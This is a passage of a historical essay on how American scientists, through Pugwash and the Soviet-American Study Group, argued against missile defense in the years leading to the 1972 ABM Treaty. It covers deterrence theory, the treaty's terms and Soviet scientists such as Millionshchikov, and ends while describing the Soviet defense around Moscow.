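# Scientists, the Pugwash Conferences and the Road to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

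## What missile defense does to deterrence, and what the 1972 treaty limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it stayed in force until the United States withdrew in June 2002. In the years before the signing, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues that such defenses would speed up the arms race and make nuclear war more likely. They made this argument at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which have brought together scientists from East and West since 1957, and in the Study Group, a smaller Soviet-American body that grew out of Pugwash. Soviet officials at first took the opposite view of missile defense, and how much the scientists did to change their minds is disputed.

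### Missiles, interceptors and second strikes

A ballistic missile fires its engines for a few minutes, coasts most of the way under gravity, and releases a warhead that falls on the target at great speed. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) covers the distance between the United States and Russia in roughly half an hour. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor designed to destroy the warhead before it arrives, and "missile defense" is the wider system of radars, computers and interceptors. In *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*, Harlan Cleveland (1967), the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that Nike-X, the system then under development, had to detect, identify, intercept and destroy incoming missiles within minutes, while telling warheads from decoys. It had two interceptors. Spartan would meet warheads above the atmosphere,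 several hundred miles from its launch site, so that one site could cover a large area. Sprint would catch whatever got past Spartan, within about 25 miles and below 100,000 feet. Both carried nuclear warheads.

An attacker can try to fool a missile defense or swamp it. Penetration aids are decoys, chaff (clouds of metal strips that clutter a radar screen) and similar devices that help real warheads get through. MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) puts several warheads on one missile and aims each at its own target, so the defender needs at least one interceptor per warhead. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, came to favor MIRV, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*. Chaff and decoys might fail, but a heavy MIRV attack would certainly overwhelm any defense that engineers could then build.

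A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second strike is the retaliation by whatever survives. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* of September 18, 1967, McNamara (1967) argued that American safety depended on "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. In late 1966 he had told President Lyndon Johnson that this meant the loss of roughly 20 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

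If both countries can still retaliate after being attacked, neither can expect to come out ahead by attacking. Strategic stability is a condition where neither side gains by building more weapons (arms-race stability) or by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability). It is uncomfortable because it requires each side's population to stay exposed to the other's retaliation.

### The argument against defense

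A hypothetical example shows how missile defense disturbs deterrence. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and a surprise first strike by either would destroy 80 percent of the other's. With no defenses, all 200 of the victim's remaining warheads could hit the attacker in return, so each country has a strong reason not to strike first.

Now A builds a defense that can stop 300 warheads. If B launches all 1,000 of its warheads, 700 still land. But if A strikes first, B has only 200 left to send back, and the defense stops them all. The defense therefore protects A much better against retaliation than against the all-out attack the public expects it to stop, so B's planners will count it as part of A's offense, whatever A's leaders intended.

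To land 200 warheads again, B needs 500 to survive a first strike, because A's defense will stop 300 of them. If the first strike destroys 80 percent of B's warheads, B must start with 2,500. A's defense therefore leads B to add 1,500 warheads, five for every one the defense can stop. If B builds the same defense, A must also expand to 2,500 warheads. Both countries then have a larger arsenal and a costly defense, and each still faces 200 retaliatory warheads, as it did at the beginning.

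Besides the arms race, the case against missile defense includes the danger of a crisis before either side has built enough warheads to overcome the other's defense. Suppose both sides have the defense and still have only 1,000 warheads each. Whichever side strikes first destroys 800 of the other's warheads, and its defense stops the remaining 200, so it suffers no damage. Because both governments know this, in a crisis even one that wants no war has a motive to fire first.

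The two dangers, a larger arms race and a temptation to strike first in a crisis, are alternatives. B can remove the temptation by fully restoring its ability to retaliate, but this enlarges the arms race; if B fails to do so, the race stops and the temptation remains. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments claimed both benefits, a slower race in offensive arms and a lower risk of nuclear war.

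The real calculations were similar to the invented one. On December 6, 1966, Johnson met McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to decide on a $10 billion defense for 25 American cities. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), McNamara said that if the United States built the system, Moscow did nothing, and the United States then struck first, the Soviet Union would lose 70 million people and the United States 15 million. He said Moscow could not accept that and would restore its ability to kill about 80 million Americans, and Washington would then have to expand in turn. He expected this to continue for two decades and cost each side $30 to 40 billion, leaving neither better off. In the 1967 speech he called this pattern the "action-reaction phenomenon". The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* identifies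 it as his main reason for having held back.

There is strong evidence that the United States reacted to Soviet missile defense. The National Academies found that the American decision to develop MIRV was in large part a response to the defense the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, and McNamara told the Austin meeting that Washington had, if anything, over-reacted to that defense. Cost also favored the offense at the time. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, remarked that $2.5 million of American offense could force the Soviet Union to spend $80 million on defense, and McNamara answered that this was the point he had been making.

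The evidence about how the Soviet Union would respond to an American city defense was a forecast. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that nobody could predict the response with confidence and that a buildup would strain Soviet resources. McNamara cited an Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate as evidence that Moscow would have to respond. The United States never built the city defense, so the forecast was never tested. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) disputes the whole action-reaction account, arguing that it survives in popular commentary because few people look carefully at what each side did.

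B could also respond by protecting its missiles better instead of building more. If a first strike destroyed half of them instead of 80 percent, 500 of the original 1,000 would survive, 200 would get through, and B would need no new warheads. Cleveland's list of likely Soviet responses included better protection for missiles, more missiles, better penetration aids, other means of delivery and more Soviet defenses. Some of these responses are far less worrying than others.

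The crisis argument had weaker official support than the arms-race argument. Cleveland told the allies that defenses on both sides "should not provide any temptation to strike first". The Pentagon had calculated the results of many nuclear exchanges, and in none could either country be confident of avoiding significant casualties, even if it spent heavily on defense and struck first. In the example, the defense can stop more warheads than survive a first strike. But in 1967 the American forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, by McNamara's count, and no defense then in prospect could have stopped those that survived. The crisis argument applied more to very good defenses, or to small and exposed retaliatory forces, than to the conditions of the 1960s.

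### The moral case for defense

Many people find this reasoning backwards when they first meet it, because shooting down a warhead kills nobody, while an attack on a city kills millions. The Soviet government thought so too. Yuri Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation in strategic arms talks, paraphrases its mid-1960s position in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". Many Americans agreed. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) insisted that no enemy weapon should get a "free ride", and objected to any balance that relied on a deceitful enemy behaving rationally.

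The strongest moral case for missile defense is that deterrence can fail. A missile can be launched by accident, or a leader may not weigh costs as the theory assumes, and assured destruction then does nothing to protect the people under attack. Wheeler told Johnson that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million American lives in a nuclear exchange, and that forgoing it would deny those people the chance to survive. He also thought a defense would strengthen deterrence, because an attacker could no longer be sure which warheads would arrive. On this view, a government that could save tens of millions of its citizens but declines to, so that its adversary can feel secure, is using them as hostages. Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led the American side of the Study Group, did not deny this. The National Security Archive (2021) quotes him in 1967 calling mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code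 by which to live", though one that had worked.

McNamara admitted at Austin that it was extremely hard to defend a policy that appeared to refuse people protection. He answered that Wheeler's figure of 30 to 50 million lives saved assumed the Soviet force would stay the same after the United States installed interceptors. If the Soviet Union restored its striking power, those people would still die in a war. Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if Moscow did not react. McNamara said yes, but that it was "inconceivable" that Moscow would not. Most of the moral disagreement therefore rested on a factual disagreement about how the Soviet Union would respond.

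Soviet planners could restore their ability to retaliate against a deliberate American strike, but that is no reason to leave a city open to a single stray missile. McNamara accepted this and saw four rational uses for a limited defense: against a small Chinese missile force between 1975 and 1985, against the accidental firing of one missile, against a small Soviet attack for purposes of blackmail, and as protection for the American Minuteman missiles in their silos. Defending the silos strengthens retaliation because more missiles survive a first strike. The other three uses assume an attack with very few warheads.

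Missile defense therefore makes sense when the attacker has few weapons and cannot cheaply add more. It would also make sense if nobody had any, because two countries that had scrapped their arsenals would have no retaliation left for a defense to undermine, and interceptors would insure each against a rival that had secretly kept a dozen warheads. The case is weaker in between. A small nuclear power facing a large defense is in B's position and has B's reason to build more weapons if it can afford them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues for a stronger American national missile defense because China has become a nuclear near-peer. But a near-peer can respond to interceptors by adding warheads, so McNamara's objection applies to China as it did to Moscow.

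### What the treaty limited, and how it ended

The signed text, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), follows the stability argument closely. In Article I each country agreed not to deploy a defense of its whole territory or lay the base for one. Article III allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometers and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, with separate limits on radars. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, which kept either country from joining them into a regional shield.

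Most of the remaining articles closed off ways around these numbers:

- Neither side could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Neither could build launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, or give other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop strategic warheads.
- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.
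- Each side would check the other with "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and neither could interfere with them. A joint Standing Consultative Commission would take up doubts about compliance.

The treaty allowed each country at most 200 interceptors at two sites, so neither could hope to stop a second strike. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a commentary at the Atomic Archive, describes the purpose as leaving each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through. The companion Interim Agreement, signed the same day, limited offensive missiles for five years.

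In July 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one area each. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow and the United States kept the one around its missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. By 1975 the Americans had shut down Grand Forks, judging that a single site had little military use.

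The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) traces the fight over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1983 program for a large missile defense based partly in space. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" reading of the treaty that would have allowed more testing, and the Senate eventually defeated it. By then, Nazarkin observes, the two sides had swapped the positions they held in 1964, and Soviet negotiators were warning that a shield would encourage an American first strike.

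On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, saying that it belonged to a vastly different world (White House, 2001). The notice went to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. When the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002, Bush said the country needed defenses against limited attacks by terrorists and "rogue states" (White House, *Statement by the President*, 2002). The argument for missile defense had always been strongest against enemies like these, with few weapons. The Soviet Union had reserved the right to quit START, the 1991 treaty on offensive arms, if the ABM Treaty collapsed, but Russia did not use that right in 2002.

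### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the 1972 treaty. Track two involves only private individuals, who may know their governments' thinking but cannot commit their governments to anything. In track one-and-a-half, officials join unofficial talks. Rani uses these definitions in a case study of Pugwash on the Effective Altruism Forum and treats the conferences as the standard example of track two. Participants in track two can suggest an idea without it counting as an official offer, but the idea affects policy only if someone takes it home to a person who can act on it.

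### Timeline, 1957 to 1972

Most of the dates come from the National Academies. The early 1967 date comes from Cleveland, and the January 1964 and May 1971 entries come from Nazarkin.

- 1957: The first Pugwash conference meets.
- January 1964: William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, suggests over lunch to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up large missile defenses. Later that year the Soviet Union parades a large interceptor through Moscow.
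- December 6, 1966: Johnson, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs debate an American defense at Austin.
- March 2, 1967: Johnson announces that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, is willing to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles.
- June 25, 1967: McNamara explains to Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, why he thinks missile defenses are destabilizing.
- September 18, 1967: McNamara announces Sentinel, a "thin" American defense against a future Chinese force.
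- December 1967: The Study Group holds three days of talks in Moscow.
- July 1, 1968: Johnson announces that the two governments will negotiate. In August the Soviet Union invades Czechoslovakia, and Washington postpones the talks.
- November 17, 1969: SALT opens under Nixon.
- May 1971: The two sides agree to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defense, with some limits on offensive weapons alongside it.
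- May 26, 1972: Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty, which enters into force on October 3.

In March 1967 Cleveland reported to NATO that the arms-race argument did not seem to have persuaded Soviet leaders. Five years later Brezhnev signed a treaty with that argument in its preamble. Scientists had been making the argument to Soviet colleagues throughout, but for much of that time the two governments were also talking directly, and the United States had begun to build a defense of its own. The question is whether the outcome would have been different without the scientists, and how much the answer can tell anyone who hopes for something similar from unofficial talks between Western and Chinese AI researchers.

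## 1957 to 1964: the scientists' channel opens and the Americans make their case

In early 1955, American and Soviet diplomats were making no progress on nuclear disarmament. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and the United States would not give up weapons without inspections. Scientists in the two countries had almost no contact on the subject. They could argue about missile defense in 1964 because a few of them had since built a channel and the Soviet Communist Party had decided it was useful.

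### From the manifesto to the first meeting

Radioactive fallout gave the scientists their motive. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than its designers expected, and fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone. One of the crew died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe how the accident broke the secrecy around these weapons and revived scientists' opposition to them. On July 9, 1955, in London, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out what is now known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which he had signed with Albert Einstein and nine others. The signers warned that hydrogen bombs had put the future of the human race in doubt and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger.

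No Soviet scientist signed. In April Russell had sent a draft to Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Moscow physicist and the only Soviet citizen among the seventeen people he approached. According to Lüscher (2020), who worked from the records of the Soviet Pugwash Committee, Skobeltsyn replied in June. He was cautiously positive but wanted a meeting to edit the text together. The Presidium of the Party's Central Committee, the highest body in the country, had approved his reply. Russell published the text before they could meet.

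Alexander Topchiev soon became the main Soviet contact. He was a chemist, a Party member since 1932 and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In October 1956 he met Russell and the physicist Cecil Powell in Chirk, Wales, to discuss bringing Soviet scientists to a conference. Russell told him that people would come as scientists, not politicians, that they would pass resolutions only unanimously, and that disputed political questions would stay off the agenda. Russell then asked what he thought about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. Topchiev said it was hard to give a correct account because he could get no Soviet newspapers in Wales and the English ones contradicted each other.

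The organizers had planned to meet in India in January 1957 but canceled after the Suez crisis. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, then offered them his estate in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and paid the costs. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there from July 7 to 10, 1957. They agreed to try to influence governments, keep scientists on both sides in touch, and educate the public. A Continuing Committee of five, with Russell in the chair and Skobeltsyn as its Soviet member, organized the conferences that followed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born British physicist, ran its affairs until 1973.

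Eaton also paid for the second and fifth conferences. American newspapers called him the "red capitalist" because he praised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. On September 13, 1960, a news agency quoted him as saying that "his" conference would meet next in Moscow because the State Department had refused to admit Chinese physicists. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, calls that report the last straw. The Committee broke with him to protect its reputation for political neutrality. Zaidi, in *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, thinks historians have been too quick to dismiss Eaton as naive, and presents the quarrel as a contest for influence over the conferences. American scientists could not take ideas from the meetings to officials who thought a friend of Khrushchev was running them. During the 1960s, each host country's national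 science academy paid for the conference held there.

### How the Party chose and steered the Soviet delegates

The Presidium of the Central Committee approved the four Soviet delegates of 1957 by name. Topchiev led the delegation, which included Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Alexander Kuzin. Vladimir Pavlichenko traveled as Topchiev's translator and aide, and watched the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. He stayed close to the exchanges for years afterward. The Study Group's files include folders for a meeting with him at the Council on Foreign Relations in June 1967 and for a visit in July 1968.

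Before Topchiev had reported on the meeting, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, saw a use for it. He pointed out to the Central Committee that scientists abroad were turning against nuclear tests and that their opinion carried weight with the public. On August 2, 1957, the Committee ordered wide press coverage of Pugwash and a large conference of Soviet scientists on banning nuclear weapons. It also told the delegates to promote the conference to their new Western contacts. By August 13 organizers had collected 198 signatures for a statement backing the latest Soviet proposal, a halt to nuclear tests without inspection. On September 6 more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow. The chemist Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate, told them how happy Soviet scientists were that the government shared their view.

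Delegates to later conferences carried written directives from the Academy's leadership. For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, the directives ran to twelve pages. Delegates were to press for a test ban, treat radiation as a hazard of weapons only, and maintain that peaceful nuclear installations endangered nobody. They were also to remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched six months before, and link it to the danger of nuclear war. For the third conference, at Kitzbühel in Austria that September, they had orders to condemn American and British military action in the Middle East and to advertise Soviet science. For the fourth, at Baden near Vienna in 1959, they had to insist on a total test ban and dismiss Western worries about verification. Rotblat remembered the discussions there as "very heated".

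When Topchiev read out a telegram of greeting from Khrushchev at Kitzbühel, several Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates simply repeated their government's position. Topchiev reported to the Academy's leadership that he had persuaded these scientists the telegram instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. The leadership would have welcomed that claim, so the Western scientists may have been less impressed than he said.

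### Loyal at home, credible abroad

The delegates believed some of what they had orders to say. Topchiev spoke of scientists' "sacred duty" to oppose the nuclear arms race, and he seems to have meant it. He also thought that Soviet science was helping to build communism, and he saw no conflict between these beliefs. Lüscher describes the delegates as having at least two loyalties, to the Party and to an international profession.

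Topchiev's report on the 1957 meeting shows how he managed both. He told the Academy's leaders that there had been fierce political disagreement, especially with the Americans, but did not elaborate. This assured them that he had conceded nothing on sensitive matters such as international control of nuclear material. He also stressed that scientists from different social systems could find a "common language" when they discussed the vital interests of mankind, which gave his superiors a reason to pay for another meeting. Lüscher calls this "speaking Bolshevik," the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase for how Soviet citizens used approved vocabulary to show their loyalty and sometimes get what they wanted.

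Abroad, the same men had to show that they were listening. They could not criticize the Party without losing permission to travel, but if they only read out its position, Western scientists would have no reason to come back and the Party would lose its audience. Topchiev avoided both outcomes by keeping away from political questions, as he had at Chirk, and by becoming a real friend of Rotblat and of Eugene Rabinowitch, the American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

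The organizers helped by keeping discussions confidential. Participants could use what they had heard but could not say who had said it. The Committee set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged dinners, concerts and walks. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes the idea that scientists could set aside their nationality as a useful myth. Delegates postured along national lines at every conference, but the myth gave them a reason to stay on good terms.

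The leading Soviet members of Pugwash belonged to the governing elite and had direct links to the Kremlin, while Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in their own countries and American officials viewed them with suspicion. The Western organizers therefore tried to recruit scientists with government connections. After the sixth conference, in Moscow at the end of 1960, officials in Washington and London began to take Pugwash seriously and send advisers to it. Anyone at a session in the early 1960s might therefore be speaking for himself, his government, or both, which makes it hard to interpret what a Soviet delegate said. His plenary statements are weak evidence of what he thought, weaker than his private remarks, particularly if those departed from the official line.

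Through Pugwash, an American scientist's proposal could reach the top of the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport in 1958 Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born American physicist, suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Topchiev took the idea home, and in June he wrote to Khrushchev jointly with Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic program, and Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for it. On June 17, less than three months after Szilard made his suggestion, the Presidium of the Central Committee told them to start planning. The talks did not take place that year.

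The talks were easy to approve, however, because they would have required little of Moscow and suited its campaign for peaceful coexistence, whereas giving up missile defense would mean stopping a major military program. Access also did not guarantee an answer. Khrushchev never replied to a letter that Szilard sent him through Topchiev in September 1959.

### The Study Group finds its leaders

Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, dates the idea of a standing American-Soviet group on arms control to the Moscow conference of 1960. This fits the account of Szilard's suggestion, which had lapsed and was now revived with more success. The case for a two-country group had grown stronger, since by 1962 scientists from twenty-five countries had attended Pugwash conferences, which usually lasted three to five days, while only the United States and the Soviet Union could decide whether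 to limit their missile defenses against each other. Kubbig judges that the scientists needed smaller and more effective forms of cooperation if their expertise was to influence politics.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took on the project. The project was officially the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, but members usually called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, or SADS. The Academy's archive guide, *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, lists Richard Leghorn, a businessman and former Air Force officer, as chairman of the first efforts in 1961, and Donald Brennan, a mathematician, as chairman in 1962. Brennan later argued publicly for an American missile defense, so the group was not made up only of opponents of the idea at the start.

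Neither chairman managed to bring about a meeting, and events made it harder. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and Rotblat recalled that this cast a deep shadow over the Pugwash conference that met in Vermont that month. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October 1962. Topchiev, the most experienced Soviet go-between, died the same year.

Paul Doty succeeded Brennan as chairman, probably in 1963, though sources differ on the date. Kubbig describes Doty as the leading American from 1962 until the project ended in 1975, while the archive guide lists Brennan as chairman in 1962 and Doty in 1963. The guide deserves more trust on the chairmanship because it is based on the committee's own papers, where the earliest dated folder with Doty's name on it covers a trip to Moscow on June 3–8, 1963. Kubbig may still be right that Doty was doing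 much of the work before he became chairman.

Doty made the June trip with Marshall Shulman, a political scientist who specialized in the Soviet Union. In August the American, Soviet and British governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow, which ended most nuclear testing except underground. Doty's committee met on August 29. The Ford Foundation, the largest private grant-maker in the country, agreed that year to pay for the project and kept extending its grant until 1975. This private money let the Americans choose their own participants and subjects without asking a government department to fund a meeting with Soviet citizens.

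Doty's Soviet partner was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who secured the Academy's cooperation. He and Doty arranged the group's business largely by cable, and their messages make up much of the surviving file. Because Millionshchikov led both the Soviet side of the group and the Soviet Pugwash delegation, his reaction to the American case matters most for 1964.

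### Udaipur, January 1964

Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann are usually credited with the paper that put the American case against missile defense at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Ruina had until recently directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which ran research on missile defense, so he knew what American engineers could and could not do. Gell-Mann was a theoretical physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

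That year, according to the physicist von Hippel (1989) in *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would not be effective against a determined adversary and that deploying them would stimulate a race between offense and defense. They argued that the two countries should therefore agree on a treaty to limit such defenses.

The two American claims, that missile defenses would not work and that they would lead the other side to build more missiles, seem contradictory but can both be true. A government has to order its missiles years before it can find out how well the other side's interceptors perform, and cautious planners assume that they will perform well. The adversary therefore builds extra warheads even when the defense provides no real protection. Together, the claims make a stronger appeal to Soviet interests than either would alone, because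 if both are true, Moscow would pay for the interceptors, gain nothing from them, and face a larger American force afterward.

The two claims called for different kinds of judgment. Soviet physicists could check whether interceptors would work without having to trust the Americans. Outside the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon and a warhead follow the same path, and a radar has trouble telling them apart. But physicists had no special authority on whether the other side would respond with more missiles, because that depended on how governments behave. Kubbig uses the term "trans-scientific" for debates like this, in which people use technical material to argue about partly political matters. He thinks the participants were really arguing about whether the weapons were feasible and desirable, and about how Americans and Soviets wanted to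 live with each other.

The Soviet delegates had several reasons to resist. Their government held that defending people was moral and attacking them was not. Soviet military planners still aimed to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, so they would have had little use for the argument that both sides should protect each other's ability to retaliate. The official Soviet goal was also general and complete disarmament, which meant abolishing national arsenals rather than keeping a stable balance between them. Interceptors make sense as insurance in a disarmed world, so a delegate who took that goal seriously had a consistent reason to want them. The Americans accepted that the arsenals would stay and tried to make them less dangerous, an approach that was, in Kubbig's words, "quite alien to the Soviets".

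Evidence in the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), still the main study of Soviet Pugwash, suggests that Millionshchikov was deeply skeptical at Udaipur. At least one other prominent Soviet participant began as a skeptic.

William Foster also raised the subject that month in his lunchtime proposal to the Soviet ambassador, so Soviet officials heard the idea from Washington at about the time Soviet scientists heard the reasoning behind it at Udaipur. But the American scientists had far more time to explain the unfamiliar argument than Foster had over lunch.

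### Cambridge in June and Karlovy Vary in September

The Study Group held its first Soviet-American meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 7 to 20, 1964. To prepare, Doty's committee met four times between late April and the start of June, then met with the American participants in Washington on June 2. Its staff gathered biographical notes on the Soviet visitors and memoranda on recent Soviet articles about arms control, and prepared an information sheet in Russian. The staff also kept in its files the statement that Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the American arms control agency, had made in April to the official disarmament conference in Geneva. The American participants were private citizens, but they knew their government's position. The files for a later meeting, in 1966, include a "Washington briefing".

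The discussions were informal and off the record. According to the guide from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, they dealt with international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and anti-missile systems. The committee had collected papers beforehand, including one by Jeremy Stone on scrapping bombers, one by Franklin Long on first steps toward general and complete disarmament, and one by Betty Lall on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. None of the folder titles from before the meeting mentions missile defense. Titles are only a rough indication of contents, but these suggest that missile defense was one of many subjects and that the Americans had not called the meeting mainly to win the argument over it.

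Millionshchikov's paper, "The Most Rational Ways of Attaining General and Complete Disarmament", dated June 8, followed the official line. The Americans might have heard little else from him in a three-day meeting, but this one lasted two weeks. They also had meals, a reception at Doty's and a great deal of unscheduled time with the visitors, who went on to New York afterward. A Soviet scientist who had rejected an argument in January could return to it several times and raise objections as they occurred to him. At a conference he would have had perhaps one exchange after a paper, in front of an audience from two dozen countries.

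In September the two sides had another opportunity to talk, at the Pugwash conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia. Within eight months, American scientists had been able to make their case at two full conferences and a long private meeting.

### Did Millionshchikov change his mind?

The sources differ on some details of Millionshchikov's views, but together they indicate that he was deeply skeptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic to it later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to the informal meetings in between. This is the best evidence that anyone changed their mind in 1964, and most of what historians say about the persuasion of Soviet scientists depends on it.

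This account has obvious weaknesses. The two witnesses were on the side doing the persuading, and people who have spent months making an argument tend to think it worked. Evangelista published his reconstruction thirty-five years after the events. He did have better material than most. In a commentary for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he recalled gaining access in Moscow to the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He also said that newer work on the Soviet case, including Lüscher's, is much richer than his own. Soviet delegates reported home after each of the early conferences, and a frank report by Millionshchikov from the autumn of 1964 would be better evidence than any American's impression of him. On the American side, the Academy's files include an outline of notes on the June session, dated six days after it closed.

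The bigger difficulty is that Soviet delegates could not speak freely. A change in instructions probably does not explain why Millionshchikov was skeptical in January and sympathetic later, because the Soviet government had not changed its position. It paraded its interceptor late in 1964, and in March 1967 Cleveland still thought Soviet leaders were unconvinced. If Millionshchikov expressed sympathy in 1964, he took some risk by departing from the official line, which makes his words more believable.

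He wanted the Study Group to continue, so he may also have been polite and let the Americans think they were making progress. Topchiev had been good at telling each audience what it wanted to hear, and his successor worked under the same pressures. Or he may have had private doubts about missile defense even in January and kept them out of a large international meeting. In that case, the June talks gave him a place to speak openly rather than changing his mind. The two Americans' testimony cannot rule this out, because they could only report what he let them see.

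Even so, it is more likely than not that his view shifted. Two people who knew him noticed the change, it went against his government's policy, and it followed two weeks of conversation on the subject. How far his view shifted is much less certain, because being "more sympathetic" to an argument falls well short of being ready to defend it to the Soviet military.

### Artsimovich

Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet nuclear fusion program, is the other scientist whom American accounts regularly name. Von Hippel, writing twenty-five years after the 1964 conversations, says that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov "subsequently" helped bring their government round to the American position. This claim may come from the first reference in his article, a footnote in a 1984 book by Raymond Garthoff, a former member of the American SALT delegation. If so, there is only one source for it, written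 twenty years after the conversations.

Von Hippel's summary gives a before and after for Millionshchikov but not for Artsimovich. It supports the view that Artsimovich ended up opposing missile defense, but does not establish that he had ever favored it. He was a leading experimental physicist and could have worked out the problem with decoys on his own. Evangelista found other Soviet citizens who had come to oppose missile defense by thinking about the technology and reading American articles, without ever attending a Pugwash conference, though he considered them unusually independent. Artsimovich may have been another, or the Americans may have persuaded him later. His name first appears in the Study Group's files on a folder for a possible visit in April 1969, five years after Cambridge. The only evidence of a change of mind in 1964 is therefore the account of Millionshchikov.

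Other Soviet participants in these debates had not changed their views. In October 1964 the Moscow journal *International Affairs* published an article by Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general who wrote about nuclear strategy, defending anti-missile systems. Doty's committee kept a copy. In early November Doty was already circulating possible dates for a second session, which the Soviet Academy would host in Moscow.

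## 1965 to 1967: governments take up the argument

The Study Group met little between the end of 1964 and December 1967, mainly because of the war in Vietnam, so Doty waited three years for his Moscow session. In February 1965 Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam while Kosygin, by then the Soviet premier, was visiting Hanoi. Crowds under official guidance attacked the American embassy in Moscow on February 9 and again on March 4. By August the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, was reporting that the Soviet government had put relations into a "freeze".

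Despite the freeze, embassy officials thought Soviet leaders would still make agreements that they considered overwhelmingly in their own interest, according to the State Department's summary of its records from those years. Kohler argued that they negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in 1966 because they could not afford an arms race with the United States in space. They evidently did not put a private seminar with American professors in the same category. The larger Pugwash conferences went on, perhaps because a Soviet scientist could attend a multinational meeting without hosting Americans while the United States was bombing a Soviet ally. The scientists therefore had less private contact than in 1964 during the years when both governments had to decide whether to build missile defenses, and American officials took up the case themselves.

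### The defense around Moscow

The Soviet Union was already building a missile defense. Unredacted's *Missile Defenses Then and Now*, which draws on declassified American records, describes how it was meant to work. Early-warning radars at the country's edge, which NATO called Hen House, would detect incoming missiles. Two other types of radar, Dog House and Try Add, would track the warheads and guide nuclear-armed interceptors, called Galosh, to meet them. Galosh was roughly equivalent to the American Spartan, though Cleveland told the NATO allies that it was less advanced.

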